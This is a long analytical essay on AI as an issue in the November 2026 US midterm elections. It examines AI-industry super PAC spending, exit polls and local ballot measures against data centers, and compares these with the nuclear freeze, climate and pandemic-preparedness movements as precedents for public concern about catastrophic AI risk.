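Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads. The network wants a single set of federal AI rules that would override state laws.

As of October 29, 2026, four people and one firm had given about 99 percent of its money. It had received about $125.8 million by then, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, their firm had given $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million.

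Public First has a similar structure. A nonprofit, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs: one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and one that is bipartisan. It supports disclosure rules for leading AI companies and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes federal laws that would override state laws.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. By September the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). This implies that Anthropic had given about $20 million more. The condition may do little to limit the group's election spending, because it can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and salaries and save its unrestricted gifts for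 elections. Many of those gifts came from undisclosed donors, so the public can't check whether ordinary supporters provided much of the money.

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's publication. In 2024, Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who then lost, and other politicians could see what might happen if they opposed the industry. Brown was running in a heavily Republican state and might have lost anyway (he won a Senate race in 2026), but the strategy can work if politicians merely believe that the money beat him. Donors can frighten politicians this way even if no voters care about cryptocurrency.

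### Ads that never mentioned AI

Most of the two networks' ads left out AI. One of Leading the Future's first ads, in December 2025, supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas. It called him a "Trump conservative" and praised American technology investment, but did not mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). American Mission spent about $372,000 to air the ad (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and Gober won the nomination. Another of the network's ads praised Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies.

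Public First's side did much the same. Its ad for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted President Trump saying that she "will never let you down." The big exception was the race in Manhattan, where a Public First ad said that Bores had seen how dangerous unregulated AI could be and had written a law to control it.

The industry had a reason to avoid talking about AI, because most voters want it regulated. Public First was on the popular side but still usually talked about something else, presumably because its strategists thought other subjects would win more votes. This fits polls in which people favor regulation but rarely rank it as a top priority.

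An ad like Maloy's can help pass a law without building a constituency. Maloy has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, so a donor worried about catastrophe might think she is worth supporting. But a voter who chose her because of Trump's praise has learned nothing about AI and won't punish her if she drops the bill. Her supporters at Public First had spent more than $950,000 by June, over twice PauseAI US's projected annual budget. The same money could have paid organizers to recruit members, though doing so might have helped the bill less.

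When industry groups did talk about AI, they sometimes promoted a local benefit. Build American AI spent at least $2.54 million on television ads in Ohio about the electricians and engineers who get work from data centers. A voter could reject that argument because of her electricity bill without having an opinion on superintelligence.

### Other candidates

Three candidates whom Public First supported won their races, and AI was prominent in the records of all of them.

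Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, beat the progressive challenger Nida Allam in a March 2026 primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First super PAC. Reporters disagree on how close the race was. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, wrote that she "sailed" to victory, while NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* described the win as narrow. If it was narrow, the money may have saved her, but she was also a sitting member of Congress. Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, promised after the November election to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards, an agenda that many people who do not fear extinction from AI would support.

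Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in the state's 11th district in November. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. His victory shows that a politician can sponsor a law the industry disliked and still win an election. But Wiener had been a state senator for years and was at least as well known for his work on housing, in a city with some of the highest rents in the country.

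Manny Rutinel's race in Colorado's 8th district is a better test, because the district is competitive and he made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign. He won, but Democrats did very well nationally that night, so it's hard to tell how much that work helped him. The Colorado law he helped write is also mainly about discrimination by automated systems, for example in hiring and lending, so even voters who chose him because of it weren't necessarily worried about an AI catastrophe.

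Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that started in June 2026 to oppose industry-backed politicians. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles and $300,000 for his challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Both were Democrats, so the national swing can't explain her victory. The group also spent against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican who lost to a Democrat. Leading the Future had supported Flint with about $590,000.

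These races may show that taking the industry's side can hurt a politician, but they offer less evidence of how voters respond to catastrophic risk. Shaunna Thomas, who founded Guardrails Alliance, attributed the election results to the revolt against data centers and to Republicans' support for the technology industry.

### What win rates leave out

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85 percent) won, according to a count NDTV Profit published before two of the races had a result. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races, or 59 percent. Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win without its support, so its higher win rate is weak evidence that voters preferred the industry's candidates.

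A fairer measure would compare each group's wins with the number that forecasters expected before it spent anything. If a group supports ten candidates with a 90 percent chance each, it should expect nine wins, so nine wins would not be evidence of its influence. If it supports ten candidates with a 30 percent chance each and six win, it has either helped them or been very lucky.

Leading the Future's record looks much weaker in close races. It mostly supported likely winners, and the riskiest candidates it backed lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarized reporting by WIRED. The most expensive of these losses was that of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline." She lost despite $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to the network.

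Party seems to have mattered more than AI policy. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). If voters had chosen mainly by AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done clearly better than Leading the Future's.

A win also doesn't guarantee that donors get the policies they wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he came out in favor of the state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

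### The pullback before November

Both networks spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. An October 29 analysis by the Intercept found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS (2026). By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although it had reported $34 million in cash, and Public First had spent $1.1 million.

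The Intercept says the industry retreated once it saw how much the public disliked data centers and AI. This may be partly true, but it doesn't explain why Public First, which was on the popular side, retreated too. An explanation that fits both networks is that ads can do more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. Leading the Future itself said that money went further in primaries.

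The retreat was also smaller than the 5 percent figure suggests, because a count of direct spending on candidates can miss Public First's transfer to Wiener's supporters and leaves out issue ads. Build American AI spent more than $5 million on issue ads in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas between September and late October.

Leading the Future lost the support of some donors. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he backed out of giving another $25 million, equal to about a fifth of what the network had raised. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. The network still had just over $20 million after the election, and it plans to spend again in 2028.

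## The November 2026 midterm elections as a test

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and voters in nearly every town where data centers were on the ballot voted against them. Some commentators called the election a revolt against AI. If they are right, AI has begun to change votes, which is the first test of a mass constituency. But most of the evidence concerns data centers, and almost none of it concerns the risk of an AI catastrophe.

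### What voters told exit pollsters

In NBC News's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, for a total of 56 percent (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten voters called corruption a crucial or major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. For the war with Iran, the figure was 74 percent, according to a post quoted in Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026). These four figures add up to more than 300 percent, so voters named at least three of the four issues on average.

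ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) has answers from about 79,500 people, and the Associated Press surveyed roughly 100,000. CBS interviewed voters at polling places on Election Day and in the weeks before it. American networks have often shared their exit poll interviews, so similar numbers from different networks may not be independent.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sampling. The question combined AI with data centers and did not mention catastrophe. Someone who blames a data center for their electricity bill, someone who fears extinction, and an investor who wants more data centers would all have said yes. Reporters then shortened the question in different ways. Nazzaro and Frazin wrote that 23 percent had called "data centers" crucial, while *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (Associated Press, via Boston 25 News,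 2026) reported that about a quarter had called "AI" crucial.

Far fewer voters picked AI when they had to choose one issue. In an NBC poll in October, 3 percent said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, cites a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month in which less than 1 percent said AI and data centers mattered most to their vote for Congress. It also cites a Gallup poll that ranked the subject tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Cato concludes that AI was on many voters' minds but defined the election for few of them.

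State results also suggest that "crucial or major" is a weak measure of what drives people's votes. Ohio's Senate race was fought partly over data centers, and the state had more local measures on them than any other. Yet 55 percent of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, about the same as nationally, and Mississippi's figure was 53 percent. If the answer reflected how much people had thought about the issue when they voted, Ohio's figure should have been noticeably higher.

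### How the 56 percent voted

Voters who said AI and data centers were important leaned Democratic. Suppose that nationally they voted 65 to 33 for Democrats. We can then work out how everyone else must have voted, if we know the national result. In ABC's tables, men were 46 percent of voters and split 49 to 49, women were 53 percent and voted 58 to 40 for Democrats, and the remaining 1 percent voted 85 to 11 for Democrats. Together that comes to about 54 to 44. (The tables date from the morning after the election, so the final margin may differ slightly.)

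If *x* is the Democratic percentage among the other 44 percent of voters, then

0.56 × 65 + 0.44 × *x* = 54

and *x* is 40. The same calculation for Republicans gives 58. So people who said AI and data centers were important would have favored Democrats by 32 points, and everyone else would have favored Republicans by 18. It is tempting to conclude that AI won the election for the Democrats.

But the war with Iran looks even more powerful than AI by this method. In the post that Hot Air quoted, 62 percent of the voters who called the war important chose Democrats. They were 74 percent of the electorate, which implies that only about 31 percent of the other voters chose Democrats. That is a gap of 31 points, compared with 25 for AI. The Associated Press reported that about six in ten of those who called the cost of living important also voted Democratic. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026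 voters find Democrats had edge*, reported that Democrats led on nearly every issue except immigration. These issues can't each have won the election on their own.

The split could also exist if AI did not change any votes. The same numbers imply that about 67 percent of Democratic voters and 42 percent of Republican voters called AI and data centers important. That would happen if people chose a party because of Trump or inflation and then adopted the themes of the candidates they already supported. Democrats campaigned more heavily on this theme, spending $234 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers, compared with $71 million for Republicans, according to a memo from Climate Power, a climate advocacy group.

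The memo also has evidence that opinion changed during the campaign. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that neither party had an advantage on data centers in August, but that by Election Day voters in battleground districts favored Democrats on the issue by 21 points. Climate Power takes this as a sign that Democrats won the argument. It could equally mean that people who had already decided to vote Democratic came to trust the party on this issue too. The poll can't distinguish these explanations unless the same people answered both times.

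Republicans provide a better test, because opposing data centers put many of them at odds with their president. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans did not want a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Pre-election polls on AI had shown the same pattern, with people holding a clear opinion but giving the issue low priority.

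Reason also reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. This doesn't prove that the ads failed, because candidates in harder races may have been more likely to run them. Another explanation, which Reason suggests, is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so voters could no longer tell the candidates apart on the issue. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the center of AI development. In 2026 he said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers, but he still lost. An issue can scare politicians into changing position and still have little visible effect on election results.

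### The data center ballot measures

The ballot measures let voters give an opinion about data centers separately from their choice of party. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta 2026), an article for the election reference site Ballotpedia, lists 41 local measures on November 3. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them. The table sorts the measures by what voters did.

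| What voters did | All states | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | 3 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centers | 12 | 8 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | 0 |
| Approved zoning, voter-approval or financial rules | 5 | 4 |
| Approved a nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected a nonbinding statement of support | 7 | 1 |
| Rejected a rezoning or another step toward construction | 6 | 5 |
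| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 21 |

The last type is the one result that went the industry's way, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

Other tallies are higher. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count by Rosebud Consulting of 44 results against data centers and one in favor. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives the same figures plus two measures that officials were still counting, for a total of 47. All of these tallies have only one result in favor of data centers, and both Ballotpedia and Rosebud put 21 measures in Ohio, so the extra ones must come from other states. Trackers probably disagree about which measures to include. One article on the results, for example, counts a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. The lower figure of 33 in The New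 Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) comes from election night, when many results were not in.

The margins were often very wide. In Ohio, support ranged from 53 percent for a zoning review in Sprigg to 87 percent for financial and noise rules in Perry, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). But these places don't represent the country as a whole, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed something and the neighbors are already angry. About half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, where the campaign group Conserve Ohio wrote a model ban on data centers above 25 megawatts and a coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities word their measures. Seventeen of the 41 were bans, and nine were nonbinding. No state voted to ban data centers, contrary to some headlines.

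Opponents of data centers in Ohio have won recalls and local bans, which campaigners against catastrophic risk have not. Voters in Piqua recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data center for Meta, each by at least 70 percent to 30. Urbana recalled its mayor with 73 percent of the vote. Both cities also passed bans. People in these places plainly voted on the issue itself, and opponents had local organizations that could collect signatures and turn out supporters. Olson's theory predicts this kind of success for neighbors of a data center. Conserve Ohio now wants a statewide ban on the 2027 ballot.

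It's much less clear that any of this would reduce the danger from superintelligence. WVXU expects projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned. Other projects may move abroad, and Cato points to Google's $15 billion data center expansion in Malaysia. A national moratorium might slow AI development by limiting computing power, but a local measure like the 25-megawatt limit in Trenton, Ohio, mostly protects local residents.

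### Why people oppose data centers

Some people might vote against a data center because they fear what companies will train inside it. A survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026 makes it possible to estimate how many. The survey's researchers described it in an article for The Conversation, which TPM (2026) republished. Sixty-five percent opposed a data center in their community, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. The researchers asked for reasons in people's own words and sorted the answers:

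- harm to the environment, 28 percent
- worse quality of life, such as noise, 15 percent
- distrust of AI and the AI industry, 13 percent
- higher utility bills, 10 percent

None of these categories is specifically about catastrophe. The one respondent quoted as fearing something "catastrophic" meant the loss of the region's water. Anyone worried about superintelligence would most likely be in the third group, along with people who dislike chatbots or distrust technology billionaires. The respondent quoted from that group wanted AI "better regulated" and "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale, but those words could refer to almost any of AI's harms.

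The article doesn't make clear whether the percentages are shares of opponents or of everyone surveyed. If they are shares of opponents, 13 percent of opponents cited distrust of AI. If they are shares of everyone, 13 of the 65 percent who were opposed cited it, or 20 percent of opponents. Either way, at least four in five opponents gave another reason or none. If a third of those who cited distrust had catastrophe in mind, which is a guess and perhaps a generous one, they would be 4 to 7 percent of opponents and 3 or 4 percent of all adults.

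This is an estimate of why people oppose data centers, and more of them may fear catastrophe than oppose data centers for that reason. Someone who complains about water can also believe that AI might kill everyone, and CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centers. But a company that promised to recycle its water and pay for its own electricity would answer the complaints of many more people than it left unsatisfied.

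Utility bills came last of the four reasons in August, but by November Climate Power was calling data centers a proxy for anger about bills. Its poll found that voters blamed data centers more than anything else for higher energy prices. Months of campaign ads may have changed people's reasons, or the poll may have prompted them to cite bills. If reasons can change that fast, a campaign might also persuade opponents of data centers to worry about superintelligence, but nobody has shown that it can.

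The August survey also provides the best argument that the issue helped Democrats. Opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 percent to 25, and opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers conclude only that ties to the AI industry may have hurt Republicans. They are right to be cautious, because a single survey can't show whether people opposed data centers before or after choosing a candidate.

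### Rival readings of the result

Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to the Free Press Journal. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offered figures in support of a similar view. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were boosters. But the article gave no comparison group. If boosters were equally common among all Republicans in close races, the figure would not show that their views on AI hurt them. Republicans also averaged 3.64 on data centers on Newsweek's five-point scale, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so heavy Republican losses would mostly be losses by boosters whatever the cause.

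Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told The Hill that the election was a referendum on Trump and his economy and that calling it an AI election was "wish-casting." His group advocates for the technology industry, but CBS News (2026) also called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump." The breadth of the Democratic gains supports this view. Bonatesta reported that by November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and had gained seats in 54 chambers, while Republicans had not gained in any. A swing that wide probably had a national cause, and voters rated the economy and the war well above AI.

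Trump's unpopularity explains the ballot measures less easily, since many Republicans must have voted for limits too. The measures make more sense as local disputes about land, water and who gets to decide. Keith Durkin, a political researcher at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that the Ohio results reflected a demand for "greater local control and strict oversight." In Upper Sandusky, where nearly 77 percent approved a ban, the organizer Angela Huffman said she objected to how the industry treated local communities, not to AI or development in general.

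Advocates of AI safety have made a more limited claim. A week after the election, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) ran the headline "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation." That claim could be true even if no voter chose those candidates because of AI.

Abdul El-Sayed's Senate race in Michigan came closer to putting catastrophic risk before a whole state. According to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), he wanted to ban superintelligence and called AI the most important issue of the election. He won, but he also tied AI to jobs and affordability, campaigned against data centers, and ran in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Pollsters would have had to ask Michigan voters about the proposed ban separately to learn whether it gained him any votes.

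## Nuclear war and climate change: how earlier catastrophic risks drew mass support

The local measures of November 2026 were about data centers, but a possible future catastrophe has been a mass issue at least once. In the fall of 1982, about 18 million Americans voted on a proposal to make nuclear war less likely. Climate change later brought millions of people into the streets. Fear of another pandemic has not, even though Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans. The three cases differ in how many people took part and for how long.

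### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that peace groups published her proposal in April 1980. That November the proposal won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it.

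In September 1981, 70 percent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30 percent called the chances "good" or "certain." In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, Cortright (2022) blames the Reagan administration for stoking this fear, because it rejected arms control and its officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. A similar share of Americans, about a third, see extinction from AI as a serious possibility. The questions differ, but it seems unlikely that the nuclear freeze movement drew bigger crowds simply because more people were afraid.

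On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people protested against nuclear weapons in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute. It was the largest political demonstration in American history until then. That fall, a proposal for a nuclear weapons freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together had about a third of the country's voters. It lost only in Arizona and three of the cities and counties. Nuclear Watch New Mexico puts the vote in favor at 10.7 million, or 60 percent.

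According to History News Network's *An Anniversary to Celebrate If You Oppose War*, the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by nearly two to one in May 1983. The Senate rejected a similar one. The House resolution was nonbinding, and amendments had made it contradictory. Cortright says it did nothing to restrain the nuclear buildup.

Voters could support a freeze in a referendum without giving up anything else they wanted, so the 1984 presidential election was a harder test of how much they cared. Polls in 1983 had found an average of 72 percent in favor of a freeze and 20 percent against. The Democratic nominee, Walter Mondale, endorsed it. Reagan opposed it and won 59 percent of the vote. If voters held the same views as the people polled, at least four in ten freeze supporters must have voted for Reagan, because the 28 percent who didn't support it could have supplied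 less than half of his votes.

Many of them may not have seen a conflict. Reagan had begun saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and Cortright thinks Reagan won partly by presenting himself as a peace candidate.

### How long the freeze movement lasted

Membership figures show how many people did more than vote or march. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 as a campaign against nuclear tests. In 1987 it merged with the freeze campaign to form SANE/FREEZE, which later became Peace Action. The figures below come from History News Network, reference entries from EBSCO and an encyclopedia (*National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*), and a Los Angeles Times report (1990) on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group against nuclear war.

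| Organization | Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANE | 1958 | About 25,000 | History News Network |
| SANE | 1984 | 100,000 | EBSCO |
| Physicians for Social Responsibility | Mid-1980s | 55,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| SANE/FREEZE | 1987 | 170,000 | *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy* |
| Physicians for Social Responsibility | 1990 | 40,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Peace Action | 2007 | 100,000 | History News Network |

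SANE/FREEZE was the largest peace organization in the country, with more than 240 local groups, but it had only one member for every 63 people who had voted for a freeze in 1982. It fell short of the hundreds of thousands of paying members suggested earlier as a test of a mass constituency. The test may be too strict, and the shortfall also shows that a movement can fill Central Park for a rally without enrolling most of the people who attend.

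Historians disagree about when the decline began. Henry Richard Maar, whose 2022 book Cortright reviewed, says that Reagan's re-election did "irreparable damage" to the campaign. Cortright calls this overstated and points out that membership of SANE and other groups kept rising. He was SANE's director at the time, so he has a reason to defend its record, but the table supports him up to 1987. Wittner says that news coverage fell rapidly after 1983 and that the movement had disappeared from public view by the end of the decade. Peace Action then lost members as the Cold War ended and regained some during the Iraq War.

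The nuclear freeze campaign drew large crowds for about three years and kept most of its members for perhaps seven. The earlier American peace campaigns were no more durable. *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman 1994) compares the freeze with a campaign to keep the United States neutral in 1936 and 1937 and one against nuclear tests from 1957 to 1963. After political setbacks, all three struggled to keep volunteers active long enough to succeed. Between campaigns, a few organizations survived with paid staff and a small group of volunteers.

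### Why it rose and fell

In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer thinks politics explains the rise and fall of protest against nuclear weapons better than organizers' tactics do. Some people always protest, but more join when experts and officials disagree openly and those losing the argument inside government turn to the public for help. In the early 1980s, arms control had stalled and its supporters had little influence on the administration.

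Meyer argues that people stopped marching because political institutions seemed to have the problem under control again. He rejects the explanation, which he associates with Downs, that they simply got tired. The movement lost supporters partly because it had won concessions. The Reagan administration softened its language and resumed negotiations, which made a freeze look less urgent even though the United States and the Soviet Union still had enormous arsenals.

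Wittner gives the organizers more credit. Forsberg persuaded divided peace groups to unite behind one demand, and she made it apply to both countries because she thought most Americans would then accept it. The campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis, away from East Coast activist groups, and worked to look respectable. Wittner also credits the movement with pushing Reagan toward arms control. That is harder to establish because so much else changed after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985.

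These explanations can both be right, since Reagan gave organizers an opportunity and they were ready to use it. But Meyer's better explains why protest has varied so much more than the danger. *Peace Protest and Policy* (Meyer, 1993) describes huge swings in protest against a nuclear policy that stayed fairly stable for four decades. In August 2023, when the film *Oppenheimer* was in theaters and nine countries together had about 12,000 nuclear weapons, activists marched to a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen people in their photographs, about as many as came to the Stop the AI Race rally in September 2026.

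### Climate change

The climate movement took much longer to form than the movement against nuclear weapons. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3 degrees Celsius. The climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee in 1988 that the warming had begun. Environmental groups already had many members, but most had joined to protect wildlife, parks or clean air.

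The first very large American climate march took place in New York in 2014, four years after a bill to cap the country's emissions died in the Senate. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a Swedish schoolgirl, began skipping school to protest outside parliament. In September 2019, 31 years after Hansen's testimony, organizers counted about 4 million people at climate strikes around the world on one day and more than 7 million over a week.

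Few of these people kept striking. In Germany, organizers counted 1.4 million strikers on one day in September 2019 and fewer than 300,000 at a similar strike four years later. In between, the pandemic had stopped street protests, and the war in Ukraine and rising prices had dominated the news.

Between 2019 and 2024, support for Green parties fell in some countries and rose in others. In elections to the European Parliament, the German Greens fell from 20.5 percent to 11.9 percent, and the French Greens from 13.5 to 5.5 percent. In British general elections, the Green share rose from under 3 percent to nearly 7. These changes are only a rough guide to concern about climate. The German party was in government in 2024 and took much of the blame for an unpopular law on home heating, while the British one was attracting left-wing voters unhappy with Labour.

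The German Greens were founded in 1980, partly by opponents of nuclear power and nuclear missiles. Even after its losses, the party won about one vote in eight, and it has had more than 100,000 dues-paying members since 2020. A party that wins seats under proportional representation gets public money and news coverage every year, even when there are no protests, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign had no similar support to sustain it.

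Some Americans care intensely about climate change, but few consider it their top concern. In 2020, 43 percent of Democrats, 22 percent of independents and 4 percent of Republicans said it was extremely important to them personally, according to Resources for the Future's *Before the US General Election, Evidence of Agreement—and Division—on Climate Issues*. In Gallup surveys in 2023 and 2024, fewer than 5 percent of Americans named it the country's most important problem. Edward Maibach, who ran a survey on global warming, says in Floodlight's *Most in US worry about global warming* that environmentally minded voters have a poor turnout record. In his survey, 62 percent of people said they rarely or never discussed global warming with family and friends.

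### Whether climate opinion changed presidential votes

An issue that few people put first may still change an election. In *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections*, Burgess and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect for 2016 and 2020. They used surveys by the nonpartisan Voter Study Group, which recorded thousands of people's votes, demographic details and opinions on 22 issues.

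They first estimated how well climate opinion predicted a person's vote, holding the other opinions and demographics constant. They used logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of one of two outcomes, and probability forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then recalculated the 2020 result as if voters had felt differently about the parties' climate positions, and ran the new popular vote through a model of the Electoral College.

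They estimated that climate opinion had moved the national margin toward Joe Biden by 3 percentage points or more, probably enough to decide the election. A 3-point shift requires only 1.5 percent of voters to switch sides, so climate could have had this effect even though it ranks low among voters' issues.

By 2020, climate opinion almost matched party. *Putting climate on the ballot* (Burgess 2024) reports that 67 percent of voters called climate change somewhat or very important, and that 77 percent of those voters chose Biden. Biden voters who called climate change important would therefore make up 52 percent of all voters, slightly more than his total share of the national vote. The sample probably leaned a little Democratic, and hardly anyone who thought climate change unimportant can have voted for him.

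The models control for 21 other issues, which helps account for voters who liked both Biden's climate policy and his position on, say, health care. But these controls can't identify voters who were Democrats first and took their opinion on climate from the party. Biden led by 72 points among independents who called climate very important, according to a passage of the study quoted in The Jerusalem Post. That is some evidence that the result isn't just party loyalty, though many independents also vote consistently for one party.

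The researchers called their 3-point figure "unavoidably speculative," the Portland Press Herald reported. Burgess later wrote, in Guided Civic Revival's *Climate change did not cost Democrats the 2024 election*, that the effect was impossible to estimate precisely, but he had no doubt that the issue helped Democrats. He defended that view again in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), against Democrats who think talking about climate loses votes.

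Burgess offers three guesses about how the effect works. Recent elections were so close that a small influence could decide them. Some voters may have connected climate with health or the economy. And a candidate who denies well-established science may look untrustworthy to moderates who don't care much about climate. If the last guess is right, a politician can lose votes over an issue that has no constituency, and a candidate who laughed at AI risk after a serious accident might lose votes the same way.

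Widespread concern about climate change did not prevent Donald Trump from winning the 2024 election. Fox News (2024) found that 65 percent of voters were concerned about the effects of climate change in their community. The "very" concerned preferred Kamala Harris by 78 percent to 20, but the "somewhat" concerned split 54 to 44. The "somewhat" concerned resemble the many Americans who express moderate worry about AI when pollsters ask about it.

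### Pandemic preparedness

Covid-19 did not produce a mass movement for preventing the next pandemic, which suggests that seeing a disaster firsthand is not the main reason people organize. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. Congress provided only a small part of it, and few voters complained.

In Pew's yearly survey of priorities for the president and Congress, the share of Americans who called dealing with the coronavirus a top priority fell from 78 percent in January 2021 to 60 percent in 2022 and 26 percent in 2023. Some decline was reasonable, because the question was about the current outbreak and fewer people were dying. But no comparable demand for preventing future pandemics emerged. Carrick Flynn's poor result in Oregon in 2022, when he ran mainly on pandemic prevention, is consistent with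 that lack of demand.

People organized over Covid-19. Bereaved relatives formed Marked by COVID in the United States and Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice in Britain, and campaigned for memorials, for a public inquiry and for officials to answer for their decisions. But the largest crowds often protested against lockdowns and vaccine mandates. In early 2022 truckers and their supporters occupied the center of Ottawa for about three weeks. Many people apparently remembered the restrictions as a harm in their own right, which made preparing for another pandemic awkward to campaign for.

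### The conditions compared

The table lists five conditions that might explain why some risks drew more people than others. The last row gives the largest crowds that demanded prevention.

| Condition | Nuclear freeze | Climate change | Pandemic preparedness | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible events | Hiroshima, then Reagan's buildup | Fires, floods and heat waves | Covid-19 | The Hugging Face break-in |
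| Identifiable victims | Few in the United States | Some | Millions of dead worldwide | None from a catastrophe |
| Local harms | Few | Many | Many | Data centers, but as a separate problem |
| Simple demand | A mutual freeze | Cutting emissions, with disputes about how | None | A pause or a ban on superintelligence |
| Existing organizations | Churches, unions and peace groups | Environmental groups, schools and some parties | Public health bodies | Some unions and religious groups, for broader rules |
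| Largest crowds | Up to a million in one city | Millions worldwide in a week | None of note | Hundreds |

Visible events and identifiable victims don't seem to be enough to draw mass support, because pandemic preparedness had more of both than the nuclear freeze campaign did and drew almost nobody. Victims don't seem to be necessary either. Nuclear weapons had killed people in Japan, and fallout from tests had harmed Americans, but most people who marched in 1982 were afraid for themselves and their children. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, because the lack of victims is one of their most obvious problems.

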